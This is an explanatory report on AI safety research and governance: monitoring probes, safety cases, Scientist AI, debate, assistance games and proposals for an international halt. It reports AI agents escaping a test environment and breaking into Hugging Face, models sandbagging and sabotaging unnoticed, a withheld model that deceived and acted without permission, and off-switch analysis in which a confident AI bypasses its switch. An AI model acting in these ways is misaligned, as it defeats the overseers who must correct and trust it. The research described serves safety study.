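OpenAI accepts that people need to stay in charge of the process. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes a blog post in which the company says that AI systems are not yet improving themselves without human help, and that nobody should try to make them do so until it is safe.

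### Looking inside the model

Much of this judgement would be easier if researchers could reliably read a model's aims directly. Interpretability research doesn't yet make that possible, but it has begun to produce tools that companies use. One is the activation probe, a small program that learns which patterns of activity inside a model tend to accompany a certain kind of behaviour. It can flag those patterns when they reappear, even if the model's output looks harmless.

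OpenAI now uses these probes as the first layer of a monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Other AI models then review the flagged model's reasoning and actions, and serious cases go to a person. OpenAI replayed the records of the July break-in at Hugging Face to see whether the new system would have detected it. In the replay, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they got into Hugging Face's systems.

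That would have been enough time to stop them. The replay was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI built the system knowing what had happened. It also doesn't show how much the probes contributed to the result. Probes find only patterns they have been trained to detect, so they are useful for catching known kinds of misbehaviour in today's models, but not for discovering an aim that nobody suspected.

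The companies also study a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This text sometimes openly describes a plan to cheat, but it may be becoming less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, says that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. Forkast reports that OpenAI's measure of how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning rose from 16.1 percent for Sol to 60.9 percent for Astra.

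OpenAI doesn't conclude that Astra is more dangerous. Its testers had instructed the model to hide what it was doing, and they found no sign of secret messages in ordinary-looking text. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra also set off about half as many alarms for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have set off fewer alarms because it revealed less of its reasoning, and the total alone can't show which.

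Astra's design lets it do more of its thinking in numbers before it writes anything down. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki had already co-authored a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's written reasoning valuable but "fragile".

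### The failures of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face was the most serious known failure of the year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the attack, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored. Nobody had asked them to break into another company. They did it because it might help with their task. This is a small example of the third step in Carlsmith's argument, that access and resources are useful for almost any goal. The agents showed no sign of seeking lasting power, and people stopped them. A sceptic can reasonably call this an ordinary security failure, though very few pieces of software could have caused it.

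The companies' tests before release had not prepared them for behaviour like this. After its own models were involved in break-ins during tests, Anthropic admitted in a review that its audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present." It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a security exercise that can't be solved within the rules. It also finds that the faulty reasoning behind the incidents is less common in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that employees using a model trained to work for long periods saw new kinds of failure that the existing tests had not covered. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on those failures and then restored access for some staff.

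The companies expect to learn from failures in limited settings. When a model fails, researchers fix the fault and add a test for it. This approach works when the first failure is small enough to survive.

Tests led OpenAI to decide in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

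Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents it as evidence that the company will hold a model back when it needs more time. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for the decision and for announcing it openly, but expects the same problem to recur. Both views seem right. The tests caught a bad model, and the company gave up a release because of them. But OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra "a significant step forward in model alignment" less than a month earlier, and the next version was worse. The plan to align each generation with the help of the last requires improvements to carry over to the next model, and this one had not. OpenAI has since released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*).

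### Putting the argument in writing

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding more strictly whether to continue training a model. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any major run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Safety cases, which aviation and nuclear power have relied on for decades, are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The guidelines treat full safety cases as a goal, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

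Some of the guidelines concern training itself. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating and should track whether it can tell when it is being tested. Programs that grade a model's work shouldn't see its written reasoning, because training could then teach the model to write reasoning that scores well while still cheating.

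Others concern the people in charge. According to *OpenAI proposes safety principles for frontier AI training*, from the Chinese technology site ITHome, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Performance reviews for the managers responsible for a run should also take its safety into account. This is a sensible response to the commercial pressure that helped to end Superalignment, although all of these managers still work for the company that wants to train the model.

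The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or its release to customers. Mowshowitz thinks full compliance would greatly improve on current practice but doubts it would be enough. The difficulty Bowkis and colleagues describe also remains. A safety case has to combine many pieces of evidence into one conclusion, and a neat document can make weak or overlapping evidence look stronger than it is.

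Outsiders may be able to spot some of these weaknesses. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has signed agreements with four independent groups. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will examine models' internal activity during training. The agreements came in the same week that California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general says were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI has not had to prove its case to a regulator, but because of the lawsuit it may have to answer some of the same questions in court.

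OpenAI's leaders have also said that alignment might not be enough. InfoCom's *OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence* (2026), a Greek report from December, describes a post by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They therefore propose common safety standards that limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that could change as trust in safety methods grows. OpenAI says society should decide how far superintelligence may surpass human intelligence, but the post leaves open how to enforce the limits and what part governments might play. To pass the first limit, a model would have to be one that people can still monitor, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

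## Which programmes seek mathematical guarantees or a different kind of AI?

The AI companies rely heavily on tests, and a test can't rule out a failure that nobody thought to look for. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Other researchers, mostly in universities, charities and government bodies, want stronger evidence. Some are looking for mathematical proof of what a system will do, and others want to build a kind of AI that would have no reason to resist people.

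### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in every situation the world model allows, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it won't.

One of their examples is a self-driving car. With some invented numbers, the process might go like this:

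1. Engineers write the specification as a ranked list of rules. The top rule is that the car must be able to stop before it hits anyone standing in its path. Staying in lane ranks lower.
2. They build a world model of the car's brakes and sensors, the road, the weather and the people nearby. Experts write some of it, and the rest comes from data.
3. The verifier checks the driving system against the top rule. Suppose the sensors always detect a person 30 metres away, the car reacts in half a second, and the brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. At 50 kilometres an hour the car needs about 21 metres to stop, so a system that never exceeds that speed passes.
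4. On the road, a monitor checks that conditions still match the world model. If they don't, a simpler backup system brings the car to a safe stop.

The calculation in step 3 covers every such encounter at once, which no number of test drives could do, but it holds only if the model matches the real world. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by just 2 metres per second every second, and it would need about 55 metres to stop. Unless the monitor had noticed the ice, the car would hit the pedestrian even though the proof was correct.

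Proofs about large systems are hard to find but can be much easier to check. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's programme plan from May 2026, proposes that AI agents search for proofs and a small, trusted program checks them. People could then use a proof from an AI system they didn't trust.

David Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, the £59 million ARIA programme, around this framework. The original 2024 plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI act only within proven limits, and to test it on problems such as balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple hoped this would persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

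That plan lasted less than two years. ARIA had set aside £18 million for a team to develop the specialised machine learning a gatekeeper would need. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that commercial models had improved so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway. He had expected to reject every applicant, so ARIA cancelled the competition and moved the money to the mathematical tools. It later dropped a planned second round of trials on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper does little good if people can get the same abilities without one. Ammann, who has since replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

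The programme now aims to make society harder to attack. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware is secure. Their targets range from the code on millions of Android devices to software for containing AI agents. There is a precedent in an earlier DARPA programme, where verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with a crew. But so far, the work needed for such proofs has grown too fast as systems get larger. None of the eight projects appears to have delivered a verified system yet, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

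The new aim is more achievable than the old one but less relevant to superintelligence. A proven container would close off one way for agents to escape a test, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, but it wouldn't stop an agent from persuading an employee to let it out. The change also makes it harder to count most of the £59 million as research on loss of control.

A harder problem for any proof is deciding what to prove. Nobody can write a complete definition of harm or a model of everything a superintelligence might do to the world, and a system much cleverer than the modellers is especially likely to find something they left out. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to define formally, and suggest using several definitions at once, overestimating the possible effects of an action, and approving a system only for a limited period, after which it shuts down unless it passes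 again. These precautions are convincing for a firewall, whose job people can describe exactly, but much less so for a system that advises a government, because most of the danger there lies in how people respond to the advice.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's LawZero wants to avoid bad goals by building an AI system that has no goals. Its proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, without preferring any particular use of the answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out the formal case for it.

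LawZero's design changes both the data and the training. Ordinary language models learn to continue human writing, and may pick up human aims along with human knowledge. LawZero would first relabel the text so that its system learns to explain it instead of imitating it. For example, the Flat Earth Society has stated that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The training data would record as a fact only that the society made this claim. To determine whether the claim is true, the system would have to find the explanation that best fits all the evidence.

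The second change is that training never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. If a system that predicts bank runs announces that a bank will fail, customers may panic and make the prediction come true. A system rewarded for such predictions could learn to start bank runs. LawZero would train on a fixed set of past data, so causing an event could never improve the system's score. Bengio and colleagues call this property consequence invariance.

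The predictor could then check the actions of other AI systems. A separate program would ask it how likely a specified harm is if an action goes ahead, and how likely if it doesn't. It would then calculate

increase in risk = ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)] − ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)]

where *p* is the chance of harm with the action, *q* is the chance without it and ln is the natural logarithm. The program blocks the action if the increase reaches a set threshold. The table uses an invented threshold of 0.7, which means roughly a doubling of the odds.

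| Chance of harm without the action | Chance with the action | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.10 | Allow |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2.30 | Block |
| 10 percent | 15 percent | 0.46 | Allow |

In the last row, the action adds five percentage points of risk, far more than the action in the second row, but the rule permits it because the danger was already high. Whoever sets the threshold would have to account for this weakness. The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which Bengio and colleagues note isn't always true.

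All this depends on the predictor being honest, and the paper's main theorem concerns the chance that training accidentally produces a dangerous one:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when predictors are taken at random before training and grouped by how well they score. *C* is the most by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a trillion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion.

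Nobody has measured either number, so the theorem's value depends on the reasons for thinking that both are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because a catastrophe would require many wrong safety judgements that all serve the same plan, and that *C* is small because nothing in the training rewards such a plan. One objection is that a single hidden goal could produce all the wrong judgements at once. They reply that a predictor with a hidden goal would either reveal it in the written explanations that support its answers, or keep giving wrong answers to questions about safety, which training penalises. That is plausible if the training covers enough of those questions. Bengio and colleagues admit that the system might still hold beliefs it can't put into words.

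The argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the predictor as a component. The last omission is important because LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the group is now working on such agents. LawZero has proposed experiments to test its assumptions. The experiments described in its *Research* use existing language models of modest size. In one, researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at a particular sentence, and the models could tell which sentence it was. This helps show whether a model can detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test a Scientist AI.

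Building one will be expensive because the design requires training a predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million, enough for about 18 months according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Particle.news' *Yoshua Bengio launches LawZero to build non-agentic 'Scientist AI'* lists the first donors as the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that a Gates Foundation grant helped bring the total to over $35 million that August. Nvidia donated computing resources in July 2026, according to LawZero (2026).

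### Assistance games

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes AI systems that have goals but are unsure what those goals are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the three principles behind this idea. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from what people do. Researchers call this setup an assistance game.

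The best-known example is *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell. It describes a robot that has a plan and three options. The robot can carry out the plan at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait while a human decides whether to press the switch. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the human, but it is uncertain whether the plan is good.

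Suppose a good plan is worth 100 to the human, a bad one is worth −200 and switching off is worth 0. If the robot is 80 percent sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. If it waits for a human who always decides correctly, the good plan goes ahead and the bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from the human's decision whether the plan is good.

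Real people make mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability *e*, and the robot's confidence in the plan is *c*, waiting is worth

100*c*(1 − *e*) − 200(1 − *c*)*e*

| Robot's confidence in the plan | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time | Wait, human wrong 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −50 | 50 | 35 | −10 |
| 80% | 40 | 80 | 68 | 32 |
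| 99% | 97 | 99 | 88.9 | 58.6 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 90 | 60 |

If the robot is 80 percent confident in its plan, it defers as long as the human is wrong less than a third of the time. At 99 percent, it bypasses the switch if the human is wrong more than about 2 percent of the time. If it is certain, it has no reason to defer to a human who makes any errors. In the top row, the robot has serious doubts about both the plan and the human, so it switches itself off.

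An AI is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give its passenger an off button. Their model, in which people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake, shows much the same pattern. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any kind of human error.

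The bottom of the table is the worrying part for superintelligence. A machine that keeps learning about people should become more certain of what they want, and a superintelligence would have good reason to think its judgement better than theirs. This might do no harm if it were right about their preferences. But Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2017 that a programming mistake could leave people's real preferences out of the possibilities the machine considers. The machine would then become confident of something false and ignore an order to stop. Supporters reply that designers can start the machine with a very wide range of possibilities and never let it rule any out completely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a machine with perfect knowledge of human preferences might still defer to people who know facts that it doesn't. That is reassuring about present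 systems, but there may be few such facts once a machine knows far more than we do.

Nobody knows how to give a large language model this kind of uncertainty either. In the most ambitious demonstration so far, in 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at Berkeley trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told the design. It reduced the number of steps people had to take. Open Philanthropy has been a major funder of Russell's research centre.

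### Debate and formal explanation

Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, proposed a method called debate in 2018 with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, when all three worked at OpenAI. It is meant to let people judge answers they couldn't check by themselves. Suppose an AI system claims that a program of a million lines has no security flaw. It divides the program into ten parts and claims that each is safe. A second system disputes the part it judges unsafe, the first divides that part into ten, and the process repeats. After six rounds, the dispute is about a single line, which a human judge can read. If the second system can always find the flaw, the first can't convince the judge that a flawed program is safe.

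In theory, a judge with limited time can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check, by reading one system's written proof. A debate between two perfect debaters would let the same judge settle problems in PSPACE, a class that is thought to be much larger and includes working out who wins many complex games.

Experiments with debate have had encouraging results, but on an easier problem than the real one. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues asked people questions about stories they hadn't read, while two language models that had read them argued for different answers. People answered correctly 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. However, the models could quote the story, and there may be no text that settles an argument about superhuman research.

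Debate also has a known loophole. Suppose the dishonest system claims that a 600-digit number is prime, meaning that no smaller number except 1 divides it. It splits the possible divisors into ten ranges and says that none contains a divisor. The honest system can quickly show that the number isn't prime, but finding a divisor could take longer than the age of the universe. It therefore can't say which range contains a divisor, and it loses the debate.

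In 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras published a partial solution. The second system gives a probability for each part instead of having to find the false one, so it can rate each of the ten as likely to be true while still giving a high probability that at least one is false. The first system wins only by showing that these probabilities are wrong. They proved that an honest system can then win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. It is unclear how often real arguments meet that condition.

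UK AISI has also sketched a safety case based on debate. It would need evidence for four claims: that the system has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest after release, and that its job can tolerate occasional errors. The first claim fails if a model deliberately performs badly during training. The fourth rules out any job in which a single lie could be fatal, such as deciding whether to switch on a superintelligence. AISI orders its research questions roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, hoping to attract people from many fields to work on them.

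Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021 to work on a related problem. Like Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, ARC studies failures too rare for ordinary tests to find, but it tries to calculate how likely they are from the model's internal structure. A complete proof about a large neural network is probably infeasible, so ARC is developing a less strict kind of argument, in which researchers assume two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection.

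Suppose a model does something disastrous only when two internal features are active together, and each is active on one input in 10,000. If the features are unrelated, the disaster happens on about one input in 100 million. If researchers discover that the same phrase activates both, they raise the estimate to as much as one in 10,000. ARC wants a precise account of which connections matter and how to revise an estimate when someone finds a new connection.

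The research is at an early stage. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC tried to estimate the chance of very rare outputs from tiny language models. Extrapolating from the models' internal activity worked better than plain sampling, but searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better still. A model with billions of parts may also have no compact explanation, in which case researchers could easily miss the one connection that leads to disaster. ARC's answer is that a computer could build the explanation alongside the model, one training step at a time, so people wouldn't need to understand it or find it afterwards. Nobody has shown that this works for a large model. Private donors, including Open Philanthropy, have paid for much of ARC's work.

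### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent much of the 2010s on more basic questions, which it called agent foundations. It wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner would behave if it were part of the world it reasoned about, could rewrite itself and had to decide whether to trust its successors. It hoped the theory would show what a safe superintelligence could look like before anyone tried to build one.

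One problem it studied resembles the companies' plan to have each AI model help align the next. A system that acts only when it can prove that the action is safe has to build a successor with the same rule. To approve the successor, it must prove that whatever the successor proves safe is safe. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, is an obstacle. If a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true", then it can prove the statement itself, whatever the statement is. A system that trusted all its own proofs in this way could therefore prove falsehoods. It can safely trust a successor that uses a weaker logic, but after enough generations the logic would be too weak to prove much.

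Real AI systems rely more on probabilities than on proofs, and MIRI made progress on reasoning with probabilities. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a method that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements long before anyone can prove them, and that learns to trust its own future judgements. It needs far too much computing power to be practical. MIRI's work on off switches was less successful. Its researchers wanted a system that would let people switch it off but otherwise behave normally. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they could do was make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

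In 2024 MIRI gave up most of this research. Its leaders, including Yudkowsky, had concluded that the theory was very unlikely to be ready before superintelligence arrived, and the agent foundations team left that summer to work independently. MIRI now campaigns for an international halt. Advocates of a halt can fairly cite this conclusion, since it came from people who had worked on the problem longer than almost anyone. But the conclusion depends on how much time is left, so someone who expects superintelligence to take longer could accept everything MIRI found and still want to fund the work.

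A more common criticism is that theorems about ideal reasoners have little to do with neural networks, which nobody designs by hand. The field's defenders think that without such a theory, researchers can't know which results from today's models will hold for much more capable ones. Some of the field's questions have come up again in newer work. Bengio and colleagues cite Garrabrant's later research because their predictor, too, has to reason about a world that includes the predictor itself. Governments have also started to pay for this kind of theory. ARIA funds a project by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, a former MIRI research associate, on what can be proved about AI systems that learn.

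### How the guarantees compare

| Agenda | What it would guarantee | Main assumptions | Shown on a frontier-scale system? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI | Software or an AI system stays within stated limits | The world model and specification leave out nothing important | No, though verified software has protected real machines | UK government, through ARIA |
| Scientist AI | The predictor is very unlikely to have a hidden goal that causes harm | Dangerous predictors are rare, and training doesn't favour them | No | Charities and donors, Nvidia, the Alignment Project |
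| Assistance games | The machine has a reason to let people switch it off | It stays uncertain, and people usually decide well | No; tried in Minecraft | Open Philanthropy and others |
| Debate | The system's answers are mostly honest | The honest side can win, and models don't hold back in training | Partly: tests on commercial models, but not the guarantee | UK government, through AISI; AI companies |
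| ARC's formal explanations | A reliable estimate of how often a model fails | Trained models have explanations that a computer can find | No; tried on tiny models | Private donors |
| Agent foundations | Reasoning systems can safely trust their successors and accept correction | Results about ideal reasoners apply to real ones | No | Private donors until 2024; ARIA funds related theory |

The agendas also differ in how much an AI company would have to change to use them. A company could add debate as a stage in training an ordinary language model, and it could run its existing models inside verified software. A Scientist AI could also check existing agents, but someone would first have to pay to train it. Assistance games would require developers to change how a system represents its goals, which they don't know how to do.

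Cost will affect which of these methods companies adopt. Thoroughly testing every new model is expensive, so companies in a race are tempted to test less. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verification could avoid much of this repeated expense, because most of the cost lies in writing good specifications and building tools, which later systems could reuse. If they are right, a government could pay for that work once and make the safer option cheap for everyone. This is most likely to work for things like firewalls and chips, where the same specification will still apply to the next version.

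## Which programmes study how to slow development or prepare society for it?

MIRI gave up agent foundations research because it expected superintelligence to arrive before the theory was ready. If lack of time is the main problem, researchers can look for ways to slow AI development or to prepare society for its effects.

### The groups and what they have produced

Much of this field began at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in April 2024. The institute said that the university's philosophy faculty had not let it hire or raise money since 2020. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which started there and became independent in 2021, studies how companies and governments should oversee the most capable models. One early GovAI paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, suggested that when a company's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers should pause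 related work too. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that the leading laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous abilities.

Oxford still has an AI Governance Initiative, which works on international agreements and ways to check that countries keep them. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk helped write a 2024 paper on regulating AI through its chips, which are easier to count than ideas or data. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small American group, has tried to list every project in the world that aims to build AGI. Any rule that has to cover every developer needs such a list. The institute found 45 projects in 2017 and 72 in 2020.

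Two newer groups study what could happen if AI progress speeds up sharply. Forethought, in Oxford, has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, for instance by making military or government systems secretly loyal to one person. It recommends that developers look for such loyalties before anyone depends on the systems. The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs, is best known for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 about companies that automate their own research. In one of its two endings, the companies keep racing and AI kills everyone, and in the other, the leading company slows down in time to fix its systems.

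These groups have mostly produced papers, forecasts and draft rules. Their work costs little compared with training a model, but most of their proposals depend on unfinished technology.

### A worldwide halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has written the most detailed proposal for stopping development. Its premise, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone anywhere builds superintelligence with present methods. A halt would therefore have to cover every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a halt might work.

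1. The US and China form a council to run the agreement and persuade other countries to join. A technical body organises the inspections.
2. Members ban any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones need neither.
3. Police and intelligence agencies find the world's existing AI chips, and officials track new ones from the factory. Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building.
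4. Inspectors in those buildings check whether the chips are running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones.
5. Members also ban research that would make general AI more capable or make violations harder to detect. Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars continues.
6. If a country breaks the rules or refuses to join, members start with diplomacy and sanctions. They could go on to disrupt its project by other means.

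The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It is also below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but companies couldn't train more like them.

The limits on chips and on training fit together fairly well. At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take between two and four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, depending on the numerical precision used. But they could reach 10²² in a week or two, so someone with a small private cluster could carry out a training run that requires approval without getting it.

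The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues don't like it either, but they include it because a limit on computing power gets weaker as methods improve. By one estimate they cite, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a training run within the limit could produce a system that would have taken about 80 times as many operations at the start. Some advances come much faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress by itself.

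Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until alignment researchers had succeeded for years at the problems they set themselves, which could take decades. They accept that no government is ready to sign an agreement, and suggest starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. If the halt began only after somebody had trained a dangerous system, inspectors would have to control who runs that system as well as who trains the next one, which would be far more intrusive.

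A related design, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would give the job to a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Chips would report their use directly to the agency, which could lower the limit on computation as methods improved.

### Could inspectors detect forbidden research?

Data centres are large, hot and expensive, but researchers can develop new methods on a few chips. According to a study cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), researchers developed about half of the methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

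A secret project would eventually need enough chips to attract attention, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Few people can do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

The paper lists 28 ways to check on the rest, and several have precedents. US regulators have paid over $2 billion to people who reported financial crimes, and an agreement on AI could offer similar rewards, with asylum for the informant's family. American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, although none has done so.

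Some of the other ideas need a lot of research first. For example, an AI system could read all the code at a company and report only violations, which would protect trade secrets. But inspectors would have to be sure that the company had shown it all the code. They would also have to be sure that the AI system was competent and honest, which is a smaller and more manageable form of the alignment problem.

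Automation could undo much of the scheme. If AI systems do most AI research, the shortage of human experts no longer limits a secret project, and copies of a capable research system are much harder to find than people. Scher notes that automation would help in one way, because few people object to constant surveillance of a machine.

### Pacing after a threshold

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favours faster innovation, published a more limited proposal in August 2026. Under this proposal, the government would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. Companies would carry on as they are unless they started doing one of those kinds of research. They would then have reason to move chips and staff from that work to other uses.

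Suppose a company uses 40 percent of its chips to let AI systems improve their successors, and its models begin to make large jumps in hacking ability every week. If those jumps crossed a threshold, the company might keep half of those chips on that work and move the rest. Some would serve customers or run applied systems, such as ones that predict the shapes of proteins. Others would go to alignment research or to finding security flaws before attackers do. The company would still earn money from the chips, so it would lose less than under a ban.

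IFP points out that AI could still improve much faster under such a rule than it does today. Its report doesn't say that pacing is needed now, and it leaves the thresholds for others to work out. IFP recommends that US CAISI write guidelines with the companies, including on how much human oversight automated research should have. It also wants Congress to give the centre at least $84 million a year.

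The thresholds are difficult to set. A threshold based on the speed of progress needs an agreed measure of progress, and IFP says that companies hold much of the relevant information. One based on a dangerous ability needs a test that a model can't deliberately fail. If officials set the threshold too low, they give up useful research for nothing, but if they set it too high, it may be too late to act by the time a company reaches it.

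Moving resources to safety could also achieve less than it appears to. A company might count work as safety work when it mainly makes its models more useful, so someone would have to check how the resources are used.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubt that voluntary pauses will restrain governments that see AI as a route to military dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads Meta's AI work. They expect rival governments to hold one another back by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

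A state may fear that a rival trying to build superintelligence will succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. The threatened state could begin by secretly sabotaging the training run. If that failed, it could openly attack the data centre's computers and, as a last resort, bomb the building. A state that expected this response would have little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that this is already the situation.

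To make the standoff less dangerous, the proposal would have states say clearly what would provoke each kind of response, build their data centres far from cities and let rivals see something of what happens inside. None of this requires a treaty, which is the proposal's main attraction.

Deterrence requires a state to know what its rival is doing. Hendrycks and colleagues say that engineering alone can't solve several problems, including how to watch rival projects, define thresholds and adapt verification as AI changes. Nuclear deterrence was meant to prevent a clear event, the launch of a missile. A training run for superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary commercial model, so a nervous government could attack the wrong one or wait too long.

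*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if companies learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles will remain as a threat, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues want better security to keep models away from terrorists, but some of that security would also keep out foreign saboteurs and could weaken the threat of sabotage that their plan relies on.

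### What public money could buy

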